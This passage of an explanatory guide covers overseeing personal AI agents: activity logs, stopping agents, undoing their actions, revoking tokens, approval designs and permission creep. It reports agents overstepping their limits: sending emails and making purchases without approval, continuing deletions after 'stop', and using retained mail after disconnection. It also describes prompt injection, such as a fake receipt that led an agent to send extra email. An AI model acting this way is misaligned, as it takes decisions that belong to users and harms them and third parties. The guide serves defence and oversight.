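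Another employee received balances for two bank accounts, although he had never shared his bank details with Muse. He feared that they belonged to another customer. Meta attributed many such messages to hallucination, meaning that the model had made them up. The employee couldn't tell from the message whether the balances were real or invented. A record of the text that reached the model would help settle this. If the balances appear in it, they came from outside the model, and if they don't, either the model invented them or the record is incomplete.

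Background runs make it even harder to notice when the agent reads something. By default, OpenClaw starts a check every 30 minutes. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed code, which the software hides from the user. This spares her pointless messages, but it can also hide that the agent read her mail. The harness should log these runs too.

A record of reads can also show that the agent did too little. If Maya asks whether any of her 40 contracts contains a non-compete clause, the agent may answer that none does. If the log lists only 23 opened contracts, she can see that the agent skipped 17 and ask again. Smyth and colleagues' coverage check works on the same principle.

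### What current products show and hide

Some products let the user watch the agent's browser while it works. A reviewer tested Muse, Dots and Instinct for Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* The reviewer found that only Instinct had no live view and no way to take over the browser, for example to type in payment details. In October, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent can manage your work* listed the same two limitations for the preview version of Duet.

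A live view lets Maya see the agent open the wrong page, but only while she is watching. She needs a record to see in the morning what the agent did at 3 a.m., and a live view provides one only if the product saves the session.

Saved memories are often harder to inspect than actions. OpenAI's Dots have the strictest limits on action when they do unprompted research, which is read-only, but they also save private notes on what they find. According to Search Engine Journal's account of the help pages, users couldn't view or edit individual memories as of 30 September, so they couldn't check these notes.

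Dots also share their plugin permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, so a mail service may be unable to identify which of the four made a request.

OpenClaw has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since the owner can read its memory files at any time but the agent can rewrite them. A better design would let Maya read every note and have the harness store earlier versions where the agent can't access them.

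An agent can act on information it has saved without opening the account again, so the record needs to cover the agent's memory. In an Instinct case listed by the AI Incident Database, after a user named Vo revoked the agent's access to Google, the agent acted on email data it had kept. Even a perfect log at Google would have shown no new access. To trace such an action, the user needs an entry for each time the agent saves, changes or loads a note in its memory.

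### Volume and other people's data

Kolt points out that developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically, but somebody still has to read them. At 60 actions a day, Maya's agent would produce 420 entries a week. Spending five seconds on each would take her 35 minutes, and five seconds isn't long enough to judge an email to a client.

The harness can shorten the record with fixed rules. On the day with 60 actions, it might list only twelve: the four emails, the order, the deletion, the three calendar changes and three reads of messages more than a month old. The other 48 would appear as counts (31 reads of recent mail, 12 archived newsletters and five drafts) that she can open if a number looks odd. The rules can hide something important, such as a password-reset link among the 31 recent messages, so she should add a rule that always lists messages with sign-in codes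 or reset links.

The agent shouldn't write this shorter version, since she would then be checking its work against its own summary. A separate model avoids that conflict, but the log contains subject lines and other text from strangers, and an instruction planted in that text could make the model leave out an entry.

A detailed log also copies information about people who never agreed to it. Amanda Williamson of Deloitte New Zealand told the NZ Herald's *Should you trust an AI agent to buy your shopping* in 2025 that anyone who gives an agent full access to their inbox also makes that decision for friends, family, colleagues and everyone else who writes to them. If the harness stores the full text of every message the agent opens, it keeps another copy of Maya's clients' contracts, possibly on the provider's servers. Chan and colleagues face the same conflict on a larger scale. Their measures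 range from less to more intrusive, and they discuss the consequences for privacy and the concentration of power.

For most reads, the harness can store the message ID, sender and date, and leave the text in Gmail. Maya can still open the message from the log. The log should leave out subject lines that contain sign-in codes. If her policy allowed permanent deletion, the harness would need to keep a copy of each deleted message, because an ID is useless once the message is gone. It could encrypt those copies, keep them out of the agent's reach and erase them after 30 days, which would give Maya a month to notice that something is missing.

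## Stopping the agent, undoing its actions and withdrawing its access

Suppose Maya sees on her phone that her agent is moving client threads to the trash. She wants to stop it, recover the threads and end its access to her mailbox, and each of these needs a different control. If she only stops the agent, its access tokens stay valid and it can start again at the next background run. Revoking the tokens alone leaves the threads in the trash, and neither step removes the copies of her mail that the agent's provider already holds.

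### Why "stop" in the chat may not work

When Maya types "stop" into the chat, she gives the model more text to interpret. The harness may hold her message until the current step or the whole task ends. Even after receiving the message, the model may propose another deletion, as Summer Yue's agent did until she ended its processes on her computer.

A stop control in the harness doesn't depend on the model. When it is used, the harness stops calling the model and blocks any tool call it hasn't yet sent. The harness could also treat the single word "stop" in the chat as this command instead of passing it to the model, which would help a user in a hurry.

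OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can pause a dot at any time. The Pause and Delete commands are both in a menu on the dot's profile, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security site's guide to OpenAI's help pages. Xcelcor checked the menu names against those pages but didn't try the commands on an account.

#### Calls already under way

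The effect of stopping an agent depends on how far its current call has got. The harness can drop a call that the model has proposed but that hasn't been sent. Once the harness has sent the call, Gmail may still complete it after the agent stops. A single Gmail request can change the labels on up to 1,000 messages, so a stop that comes a second late can leave hundreds of threads with the wrong labels. Helper agents and programs that the agent started on a computer may also keep running unless the harness ends them.

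A stop can also leave the outcome of a call unknown. If the harness cuts the connection before the shop responds, it will have no record of whether the shop accepted the toner order, and the agent may order again after a restart. Some payment services prevent duplicate orders with an idempotency key, a unique code attached to a request. The service ignores a second request with the same code. The harness should record the interrupted call as "outcome unknown" rather than "failed", and Maya should check her shop account before she reorders.

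#### Stopping from a phone

Agents often run in the background while the user is away from her computer, so she needs a stop control on her phone. Dots and Duet run in the cloud, so the phone can send the command straight to the provider's servers. If the agent runs on a home computer, someone at home can stop it by unplugging the computer. From anywhere else, the user needs a remote connection to the harness that still responds while the model is busy. In both cases, the phone should show when the harness stopped and which tool calls have an unknown outcome.

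Maya can test the pause control on harmless work. She asks the agent to label 50 old newsletters one at a time, pauses it from her phone after the first few, and counts the labels a minute later. One or two extra labels probably came from calls already under way. If all 50 newsletters have labels, the pause took effect too late to help.

### What Maya can undo

How long Maya has to reverse an action depends mostly on the service. The periods for mail and calendar entries below are Google's.

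| What the agent did | Recovery window | What Maya can do | What she can't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived mail | No limit | Move it from "All Mail" back to the inbox | A deadline she missed in the meantime |
| Moved mail to the trash | 30 days | Move it out of the trash | The loss, once Gmail has deleted the mail permanently |
| Sent mail | 5 to 30 seconds, in Gmail's own apps | Press "Undo", or later send a correction | What the recipient has already read |
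| Invited a client to a meeting | None for the invitation | Cancel the meeting and notify the client | The client has seen the invitation |
| Bought something | Set by the shop; cancelling often becomes impossible at dispatch | Cancel or return it | Return postage, and some fees |
| Disclosed information | None | Replace passwords and card numbers | The recipient's knowledge of everything else |

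Maya can restore trashed mail for 30 days, unless the agent has full access and has deleted the messages permanently. In a business account, an administrator can restore permanently deleted mail for another 25 days, but Maya's account is private and has no administrator.

Gmail's "Undo" works by holding a message for five seconds, or for up to 30 if the user changes the setting. Only Gmail's own apps do this, so a message sent through a connector will probably leave at once. A harness could hold every outgoing message for ten minutes and notify Maya, giving her time to cancel it. The delay would rarely bother a client, but it protects her only if she looks at her phone in that time.

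Google Calendar keeps deleted events in the trash for about 30 days, so Maya can recover an appointment the agent deleted. If the agent moved her dentist's appointment, the trash won't contain the earlier version, and she needs the activity record to find the old time.

US law gives Maya no general right to cancel an online purchase just because she has changed her mind, but consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery. The US federal three-day cooling-off rule covers certain sales made at home or at temporary locations, not online orders, so Maya depends on the shop's own policy. If the agent has started a subscription, cancelling it may stop later payments without refunding the first.

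Restoring many items at once requires a precise list of what the agent moved, because the trash also contains messages that Maya threw away herself. An ordinary program can use the message IDs from the harness's log to restore just the threads the agent moved. Maya shouldn't give this job to the agent, which could repeat the misunderstanding that caused the problem.

### Revoking the tokens

Maya can withdraw access with the disconnect button in the agent's settings or on the Google account page that lists outside apps with access. In an emergency she should use Google's page, because Google then refuses the agent's access tokens even if the agent's provider does nothing.

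When a user clicks disconnect, a careful provider revokes the token by following RFC 7009, the IETF's standard for token revocation. The provider's software sends the token to the service's revocation address and identifies itself as the client that received it. The service checks this, invalidates the token and confirms. If the provider only deletes its own copy, the token stays valid, and anyone else who has obtained it may still be able to use it.

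Which token the provider sends also matters, because if the service revokes only the access token, the harness can use the refresh token to get a new one. RFC 7009 therefore requires services to support revoking refresh tokens, and recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When a service that supports both is asked to revoke a refresh token, it should also revoke the access tokens based on the same consent. Google also revokes the refresh token when asked to revoke its access token.

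The agent may still have access for a while after Maya revokes it. Some services check an access token's signature and expiry time without checking with the issuing server whether the token has been revoked. At such a service, a one-hour token could work for almost an hour after revocation. Google also warns developers that a revocation may take some time to have full effect. Maya should therefore stop the agent before she revokes its access.

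Changing the user's Google password is not a reliable substitute for revoking the agent's access. It cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail permissions, but a token that covers only the calendar can survive.

Users also have to disconnect each account separately. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that disconnecting one account stops future access through that connection, while other connected accounts can stay active. If Maya has connected two mailboxes, she has to disconnect both. A connection managed by an employer may keep working for other staff after one person disconnects.

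### Sessions and tasks that continue

Revoking a Gmail token does not end the agent's access to a shop account that it has opened in a browser. Since 2 December 2026, dots have been able to sign in to supported websites with a saved login if the user approves. Xcelcor points out that the user approves the sign-in once, not on every visit, because the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

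To end a session sooner, Maya can clear the cookies for one site or for all sites in the settings of the dot's cloud browser. This removes the browser's copy, but the website may still accept a copy that someone else has taken. If the shop offers to sign out all devices, she should do that too, because it cancels the sessions at the shop. Disconnecting 1Password, one of the password managers that dots can use, stops the dot from using it for new sign-ins but normally doesn't end sessions that are already open.

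Scheduled tasks can also remain after an account is disconnected, so Maya has to delete them separately. If she disconnects Gmail but leaves a morning mail check in place, the check may still start, fail to open the mailbox, and continue with her other accounts or saved notes. If she later reconnects Gmail, a task she has forgotten could start reading her mail again.

Any Gmail filters or subscriptions the agent set up also stay in force, so Maya has to remove them in Gmail and the shop.

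### Instinct's copies of a disconnected mailbox

On 21 August 2026, the AI product founder Claire Vo reported that Instinct had summarised her email three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675*, the Google connector was off, but Instinct had kept copies of her mail so that it could search them later. The last stored message reportedly dated from before the disconnection, and nobody has confirmed that Instinct continued to read her Gmail account.

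*Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), a critical blog post from The AI Downside, reports that when Vo asked Instinct about the summary, it replied that it had stored the emails in plain text for later searches. A model's description of its own storage is weak evidence that the emails were in plain text. The summary is stronger evidence that copies existed, because Instinct produced it while the connector was off.

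Another tester, Peter Yang, said Instinct wouldn't delete its records of his Gmail until the company added a deletion tool, which it did after public complaints. The tool does more about retained mail than the company's general assurance that it takes early users' concerns seriously, but users still have to know that disconnecting and deleting are separate steps. The AI Downside also reports that Instinct's terms claimed a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store and use users' material, including for training its models. Under such terms, users have little reason to assume that the company will delete anything when they disconnect.

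After revoking the agent's access, Maya can check whether it can still read her mailbox or is only using copies it kept. She waits at least an hour, emails herself a message containing an invented phrase, and asks the agent what the message says. If the agent can quote the phrase, it still has access. If it knows only older messages, it is probably using copies.

### What a dot keeps

OpenAI says that disconnecting an app from a dot stops new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved. On its general page about connected apps, the company adds that existing chats, archived chats, saved files and memories also remain. Users have to delete each of these separately.

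As of 3 December, users still couldn't selectively delete a dot's own memories, according to Xcelcor. Dots and ChatGPT also share memories. Turning off ChatGPT's Memory setting stops the sharing, but the dot keeps what it already has.

According to Search Engine Journal, a user can reset the dot, which deletes its conversations, saved memories and scheduled tasks together. If Maya resets her dot to remove one client's contract from its memory, she also loses all the useful information it has saved about her work and the conversations that could help her work out how a mistake happened.

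Deleting a chat in ordinary ChatGPT doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT made from it, so OpenAI tells users to delete both and to remove the information anywhere else it appears. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, so Maya can't assume that a memory she deletes is gone from the company's systems right away.

### What Maya should do first

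On that Saturday evening, Maya has her phone and a few minutes. She should take these steps in order:

1. Pause the agent with the harness's own control. This is the quickest way to halt work in all her accounts at once. She should not delete or reset the agent yet, because she may lose evidence of what happened.
2. Remove the agent's access in her Google account. This works even if the pause fails. The mailbox comes before the other accounts because password-reset links arrive there.
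3. Freeze the virtual card in the issuer's app. The agent may still have a signed-in browser session at the shop, and she can unfreeze the card later. If the agent is spending money rather than deleting mail, this step should come before the second.
4. End the browser sessions and change the shop password. If she does this before the agent has lost access to her mail, it could read the new reset link or code.
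5. Save the activity record, with screenshots if there is no export. She needs the message IDs to restore the right threads, and she may need evidence for a dispute with the shop.
6. Cancel whatever hasn't taken effect, such as an order the shop hasn't dispatched or an email scheduled for Monday. She should also remove any new filter or forwarding rule, because it affects every message that arrives.
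7. Write to anyone who received a false promise or private information. Jonas may already be planning around a delivery date she can't meet, and an early correction gives him time to find another translator.
8. Restore the trashed threads and check the calendar. Gmail allows 30 days for the threads, so this can wait until Sunday unless an appointment is close.
9. Delete the scheduled tasks and the provider's stored copies, and reset the agent if there is no finer control. This comes last because she can't reverse it, but she should do it before she lets the agent run again.

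## How much the agent may do without asking

Before Maya lets the agent run again, she has to decide which actions need her approval. If it asks about everything, it will use up much of the time it was meant to save, but if it never asks, it might promise Jonas a translation by Friday and she would find out only when he asked where it was. Dots, Duet and Muse each ask before some actions but not others, and their makers differ on which actions need approval.

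### Four designs

Of the agent's 60 actions on the invented day, 39 only read mail or saved drafts. The other 21, including all three oversteps, changed something in Maya's accounts or reached another person. She could handle those 21 in four ways.

| Design | What happens to the 21 actions | What it saves her | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | Maya carries out each one herself | Searching, sorting and writing | Nothing gets finished while she is away |
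| Ask first | The agent carries out each one after she approves it | The clicking as well | 21 requests a day, which she may stop reading |
| Mixed | Archiving and calendar changes run; she approves the emails, the order and the deletion | 15 of those 21 requests | Mistakes in the actions that run freely, such as the moved dentist's appointment |
| Act and report | Everything runs, and she reads a report in the evening | All the requests | All three oversteps happen, and she can't take back the email |

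Account permissions can enforce just one of the designs, "suggest only", by limiting the agent to read-only access to Gmail. The other designs need a permission that includes sending, so they depend on the harness to hold back the emails Maya hasn't approved.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The user can be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, an approver who decides only the risky or difficult steps, or an observer who watches and can switch the agent off. The mixed design makes Maya an approver, and "act and report" makes her an observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a model that writes better replies to Jonas need not be allowed to send them.

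### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is to ask when the chance that an action is unwanted, times the loss if it is, exceeds the cost of asking:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance, *L* is the loss and *c* is the burden, including Maya's time, the interruption and any harm from the delay.

Suppose she values her time at $60 an hour. If the agent wrongly archives a message, she usually spends two minutes finding it, which costs her $2. One wrongly archived message in a hundred contains a $500 job that she then misses, which adds $5 to the average loss. An unwanted email to a client costs her $400 on average, in discounts, rushed work or lost goodwill. These figures are invented, and the chance of a mistake is the same in both columns.

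| | Archiving a newsletter | Emailing a client |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is unwanted | 2% | 2% |
| Average loss if it is | $7 | $400 |
| Expected loss | $0.14 | $8 |
| Cost of asking | $0.25 (15 seconds) | $1 (one minute) |
| Result | Don't ask | Ask |
| Chance at which the answer changes | 3.6% | 0.25% |

The calculation assumes that asking prevents the whole loss, but Maya may approve a bad email without noticing what is wrong with it. If she catches half of the bad emails, asking about an email is worth $4 instead of $8, which is still well above the $1 it costs.

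Delay can reverse the result. Suppose Jonas offers a $600 job to several translators at 11 p.m. and will take the first who accepts. If waiting until morning gives Maya an extra 10% chance of losing the job, the delay costs her $60 on average. Asking her costs $61, including the delay, and prevents at most $8 of expected loss, so by the rule the agent should accept the job without asking her.

But the agent has options between accepting the job and waiting. If Jonas is on Maya's list of regular project managers, it can send him a short acknowledgement and promise that she will answer at eight. That may not hold the job for her, but it commits her to much less than accepting would. It is worth looking for a smaller action like this before applying the rule.

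### Four problems with the rule

The most obvious problem is that nobody knows *p*. The 19.2% overstep rate in AuthorizationBench comes from tasks built to tempt the agent, so it isn't the rate in Maya's mailbox. OpenAI's own tests, reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*, were also deliberately difficult, so they don't give that rate either. In simulated workplaces with the default confirmation policy, OpenAI classed 3% of outcomes as misaligned with GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, and 8% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

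Maya can work backwards from the last row of the table instead. She only needs to know whether the chance that an email is unwanted could be above 0.25%, or one in 400. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent actions contain no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. She would need about 1,200 emails without a mistake before she could stop checking them, which would take 300 days at four a day. For archiving, 84 decisions without a mistake would be enough, which would take a week at 12 newsletters a day.

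This is also a reason to apply the rule to kinds of action in advance and have the harness enforce the result. If the model instead estimates *p* for each action while it works, its estimate will be wrong in just the cases where it has misread her instruction.

Errors also come in batches, but the rule of thumb assumes that actions are independent. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Matt Robb complained that his agent, Muse, had given a buyer his home address without permission, but later explained that he had granted it. Muse had written a message template that included the pickup address, and he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", expecting the agent to check with him again before sharing the address. Instead, it sent the message to everyone who made an offer.

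For batches, Maya should apply the rule to the decision behind the actions. Suppose the agent decides that a certain sender's 40 messages are newsletters. If it's wrong, it misplaces all 40, so the expected loss from the decision is 0.02 × 40 × $7, or $5.60. Maya can check the sender and a few subject lines in a minute, so the agent should ask once about the sender and then archive the messages without asking. Asking about each message isn't worthwhile, because each question costs 25 cents and the expected loss per message is 14 cents.

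The loss may also fall on someone else. If the agent accepts Jonas's job and Maya has to withdraw, Jonas loses a day and his client may miss a deadline. Maya should include those losses in *L*, though she will tend to underestimate them because she doesn't bear them. A company choosing default settings will tend to underestimate such losses too, because it may lose customers who tire of approval requests, while most of the damage from a bad email falls on the user and the recipient. The company's defaults may still be reasonable, but users have a reason to check them.

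The fourth problem is that an overstep can matter even when it causes no material harm. Katie Jacobs Stanton called the email that Instinct sent without asking her "innocuous", so the loss was close to zero and, under the rule, the agent would have been right to send it. She still disconnected her mailbox, objecting that the decision belonged to her. Adding her lost trust to *L* would not meet that objection, because the agent could still send the email without asking whenever the calculation favoured sending it.

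The rule therefore helps Maya set the authorised scope and applies to gaps in her instructions. It doesn't apply where she has already decided. She told the agent to show her anything before it goes to a client, so the agent may not skip that step even if it calculates that a particular email is harmless.

### What Dots, Duet and Muse do without asking

The table below compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta claimed about their products in the autumn of 2026. The Dots claims come from OpenAI's help pages and launch statements, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* and Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*. The Duet claims come from Anthropic's statements in Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), The Indian Express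 and ETV Bharat. The Muse claims come from Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) and the settings described in Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026).

| | Dots | Duet | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without asking | Reading connected sources, saving private notes, and other actions that its built-in rules allow | Morning briefings, checks every few hours, and other actions that the reviewer model passes | Searching, comparing, planning, and reviewing connected email for anything important |
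| Needs approval | Purchases, and anything the rules mark for approval | Potentially sensitive messages, payments, signatures, deletions | Sending email, buying, and by default other actions that may share information or make important changes |
| Needs approval every time | Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, with a fingerprint or face check | Payments, creating accounts | Purchases |
| Off limits even with approval | Changing passwords, which stays with the user | Using someone else's account, trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, sending out credentials or full card numbers | Using one-time codes and password-reset links from connected email, which Muse ignores |
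| What the user can change | Custom Rules that allow an action, require approval or block it | How often Duet messages her, and about what | "Ask for some actions" or "Always ask", how long a permission lasts, and whether Muse can only read her email |
| Background runs | Unprompted research is read-only; scheduled tasks follow other rules | The same approval rules as other work | Email review, within the permissions she has granted |

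These are company claims, not test results. Claude's "Needs approval" setting once failed Michael and Roesner's draft test, so it's worth trying each setting on something harmless first.

Small differences in wording can determine whether an email waits for Maya's approval. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic said when it announced Duet that the agent was designed to ask before it "sends a message". Help Net Security later reported that Duet asks before sending *potentially sensitive* messages. If the later wording is exact, something has to determine which messages are sensitive. A reply such as "Yes, that works" contains no diagnosis or card number, but it could commit Maya to a week's work.

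Muse has a similar gap. Meta says Muse shows the user an email and waits for her approval before sending it. Meta also says purchases need approval every time, but for other tasks she can let Muse proceed without asking and choose for how long. Those other tasks seem to include sending messages, as they did for Robb.

Muse has two permission settings, one for connected apps and one for the web. Both default to the less strict choice, which lets Meta's software determine which changes are important. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* doubts that the software can always identify what is low-risk and suggests starting with "Always ask".

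Dots' Custom Rules come closest to the policy Maya wrote, because they can also allow an action, ask about it or block it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) presents them as a way for users to set their preferences, alongside a separate check before a dot acts. These settings differ from rules that users type into the chat. Tom's Guide warns that telling a dot to keep something private doesn't restrict the dot's access to it.

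All three products have such a second check. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that every contact between Muse and the outside world passes through a component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. He also admits that letting Muse run unattended inside Meta "didn't always work out as planned" and that Muse will still make mistakes. Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who demonstrates a prompt injection that affects one user.

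Some actions should stay off limits even if Maya would approve them. Suppose the agent moves $20,000 between her accounts, with a 1% chance of an error that loses the money, and she would miss half of such errors when approving transfers. The expected loss is $100 per transfer, far more than the value of the few minutes she would spend making the transfer herself. Anthropic's ban on moving money between accounts makes sense for this reason, although a user who only ever moves $50 would lose a convenience for little benefit.

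#### Instinct and OpenClaw

The clearest evidence of what Instinct does without asking comes from its users. It sent an email that Stanton had not approved and used store credit for a purchase that Annica Benning had not approved. A user could test whether it asks first in both cases by using a message addressed to herself and a small store credit.

OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own computers. The owner configures which tools it can use during its half-hourly checks. The owner can also change any restriction in the software, so nothing is off limits in the way that securities trading is for Duet. OpenClaw offers the most freedom of the five, but its owner has to do the work that a company does for users of Dots or Duet.

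### Background runs that only read

OpenAI has set the firmest published limit on unprompted work. In what it calls "proactive research", a dot looks for useful updates before the user asks, but the research tools can't directly send messages to others, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Search Engine Journal reports that neither the dot nor the user's Custom Rules can override these restrictions.

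A dot that opens a hostile email during such research therefore has no tool for forwarding Maya's contracts. In terms of Meta's Rule of Two, the limit removes most of property C, the ability to change something or communicate externally. But the dot can still save private notes, and an instruction planted in a note could influence it later, when it has its other tools back. OpenAI claims only that the research tools can't do these things "directly".

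The read-only guarantee for proactive research doesn't extend to scheduled tasks, such as a morning mail check that Maya tells a dot to run. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can also start in response to supported events in Gmail. If a task starts when mail arrives, a stranger can choose when the agent runs and some of the text it reads. Maya should set a Custom Rule that blocks sending or requires her approval for it, then test the rule on a scheduled task.

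Pausing the dot may not stop this work either. According to Tom's Guide, users may have to stop separately scheduled tasks one by one, along with any work the dot has passed to ChatGPT Work or Codex.

Muse lets Maya set a limit on her email account, so that Muse can read her email but not send any. The limit applies whether she, a schedule or an incoming message started the work, so it also blocks replies she has approved and might want sent during the day. Duet applies its usual approval rules to background routines, so it can prepare an email overnight and leave the approval request for her to answer in the morning.

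Users often lose very little by letting an agent do only read-only work without asking. Engadget describes an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. Waiting for his approval delayed the already late invoice by a few hours at most, and without the agent he might not have sent it at all.

Jonas's offer at 11 p.m. is one of the less common cases where the delay matters. Even then, letting the agent act without asking wouldn't guarantee a fast reply. Engadget reports that Duet checks accounts only every few hours because constant checking would use up the subscriber's allowance much faster. Business Today adds that Duet can misjudge what is urgent and miss updates between checks.

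### What people choose

In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance mostly chose "ask". In practice, many users give agents more freedom over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

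Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but people whose agents made a mess may have stopped using them before they became experienced, which would bias the comparison. Programmers can also usually restore an earlier version of their files, whereas Maya can't take back an email once Jonas has read it. Nor can she watch the agent work when it runs in the background at 3 a.m.

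The same study found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. An agent's own questions can therefore be an important part of oversight. But these questions help only if the agent asks before acting, and in AuthorizationBench, most agents that asked questions and also overstepped their authority asked too late.

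*Autonomy Matters* (2025) studied the attitudes of 450 participants, who each saw one of nine combinations of how much autonomy an agent had and how it used personal information. When the agent personalised its work without regard to their privacy preferences, people were more worried, trusted it less and were less willing to use it. These effects were weaker when the agent had intermediate autonomy than when it had none or full autonomy.

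This suggests that users may more readily accept a mixed design when the agent knows a lot about them. But the experiment measured concern, trust and willingness to use an agent. It did not measure how many mistakes people prevented, and someone who feels in control of an agent can still approve a bad email.

### The case for more autonomy, and for less

The companies that build personal agents argue for more autonomy. The strongest form of their argument is that people lack the time to do everything they need to, so invoices go unsent, refunds go unclaimed and insurance renews at a higher price. An agent that acts can complete such tasks while the user is asleep, in a meeting or on holiday, rather than adding suggestions to their to-do list. Engadget quotes OpenAI as saying that dots are at their best when they deliver finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask".

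The companies also argue that frequent approval requests are unsafe. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that too many of them "teach people to tap through them". In its study with paid testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than a reviewer model did. If the same holds for email, giving an agent less freedom would in practice mean that a tired user approves its requests without checking them properly. On this view, a user who insists on seeing everything is less safe than she feels, because she misses the important requests among the unimportant ones.

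The case for less autonomy comes mainly from people who have tested the agents. Tom's Guide recommends letting a dot draft emails but not send them, because it may not understand the nuances of a relationship. It also points out that a budget is a limit on spending, not permission to spend. Maya might tell an agent that she has $100 for a new desk lamp and be annoyed if it buys one without asking her.

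Their stronger argument is that users often don't know how much they have allowed. Robb chose "allow always" without realising what it covered. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., found that Muse's Mac app could read his text messages, although he was sure he had denied it access. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Aten answered, in a comment quoted by Engadget, that even if he had clicked something unknowingly, a product shouldn't leave people "surprised by this kind of thing". If a user didn't understand a broad permission when she gave it, it is weak evidence of what she wants.

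The two sides disagree more about sending email than about archiving it. The argument that people approve requests carelessly doesn't settle that disagreement, because it supports replacing many of the requests with review by a model, not removing the check. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex with planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time when a model reviewed the agent's actions and 19.03% when the agent had full access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The test covered attacks on coding agents, so it doesn't show how well a reviewer model would judge a friendly but unwanted reply to Jonas.

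Maya's figures also suggest that most of the time saved comes from the first steps towards autonomy. If each of the 21 actions takes her a minute under "suggest only", she spends 21 minutes a day on them. The mixed design leaves her with six requests and saves her 15 minutes a day, or about 62 hours over 250 working days. Moving to "act and report" would save her only six more minutes a day.

She spends four of those six minutes checking emails to clients. If each email has a 2% chance of a $400 mistake, the expected loss is $32 a day. Checking prevents $16 of that even if she catches only half the mistakes, and her time costs $4. Before letting the agent send these emails on its own, she would need to believe that fewer than one in 200 is unwanted, and after a few weeks with the agent she doesn't have the evidence for that.

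## Reviewing and changing the agent's authority over time

Maya's agent adds about 60 entries a day to its record, so she gradually collects the evidence she would need before giving it more authority. Meanwhile, she connects more accounts, old approvals stay in force, the provider updates the model, and she checks less carefully because nothing has gone wrong.

### How access builds up

Companies call the first of these problems privilege creep. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) attributes it to permissions being easier to grant than to revoke. The paper describes a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker got in through an old test account that had accumulated elevated privileges.

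A personal agent asks for access when it needs it for a task Maya wants done, and nothing reminds her to withdraw that access afterwards. Read-only connections accumulate especially easily. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give AI agents. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Since reading leaves no trace in an account, a forgotten read-only connection can go unnoticed for years.

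*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this build-up. At each step of a task, it counts the permissions that the agent can still use, has needed before and won't need again, then adds up the counts. Maya could do the same by month. Suppose she lets the agent edit her main calendar for one rescheduling job in October, connects her cloud storage for a tax question in November, and connects a travel site for a trip in December. If she removes nothing, the unneeded access adds up to 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 permission-months by the end of March. If she removes each permission at the end of the month in which she last needed it, the total is zero.

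Leftover access matters most when something else goes wrong. Yu and colleagues tested an agent running on Qwen2 7B, a small, older model, that had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the thread. After the approved reply went out, the agent received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another email to an outside address. It sent the second email in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired after the first email. The agent finished its legitimate work either way. This was a single simulated workflow, and the researchers relied on knowing what each step would need to make the permissions expire. Maya doesn't have that knowledge, but she can look for access the agent hasn't used in the past month.

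Some leftover permissions are hard to find. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, new sessions started without the folder permissions they had granted earlier, but old sessions kept theirs and regained them when reopened. The researchers found no way to withdraw that access inside the app. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's dots can use connections that the user set up earlier for ChatGPT, from a catalogue of more than 4,000 apps.

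A permission can also spread to new purposes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, calls this privilege drift. If Maya lets the agent send one invoice to an agency, and the agent saves the note "Maya is happy for me to send invoices", the note turns her single approval into a standing permission she never gave. An agent that starts each task afresh doesn't have this problem, because its permissions reset. The survey found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with an agent's authority.

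An agent's access can grow without the user doing anything. Google's Gmail connector had no tool for sending mail in the summer of 2026 but had one by late November. A new model can change the agent's behaviour as much as a new tool can, as AuthorizationBench suggests, where models varied widely in how often they overstepped their authority.

### Why attention fades

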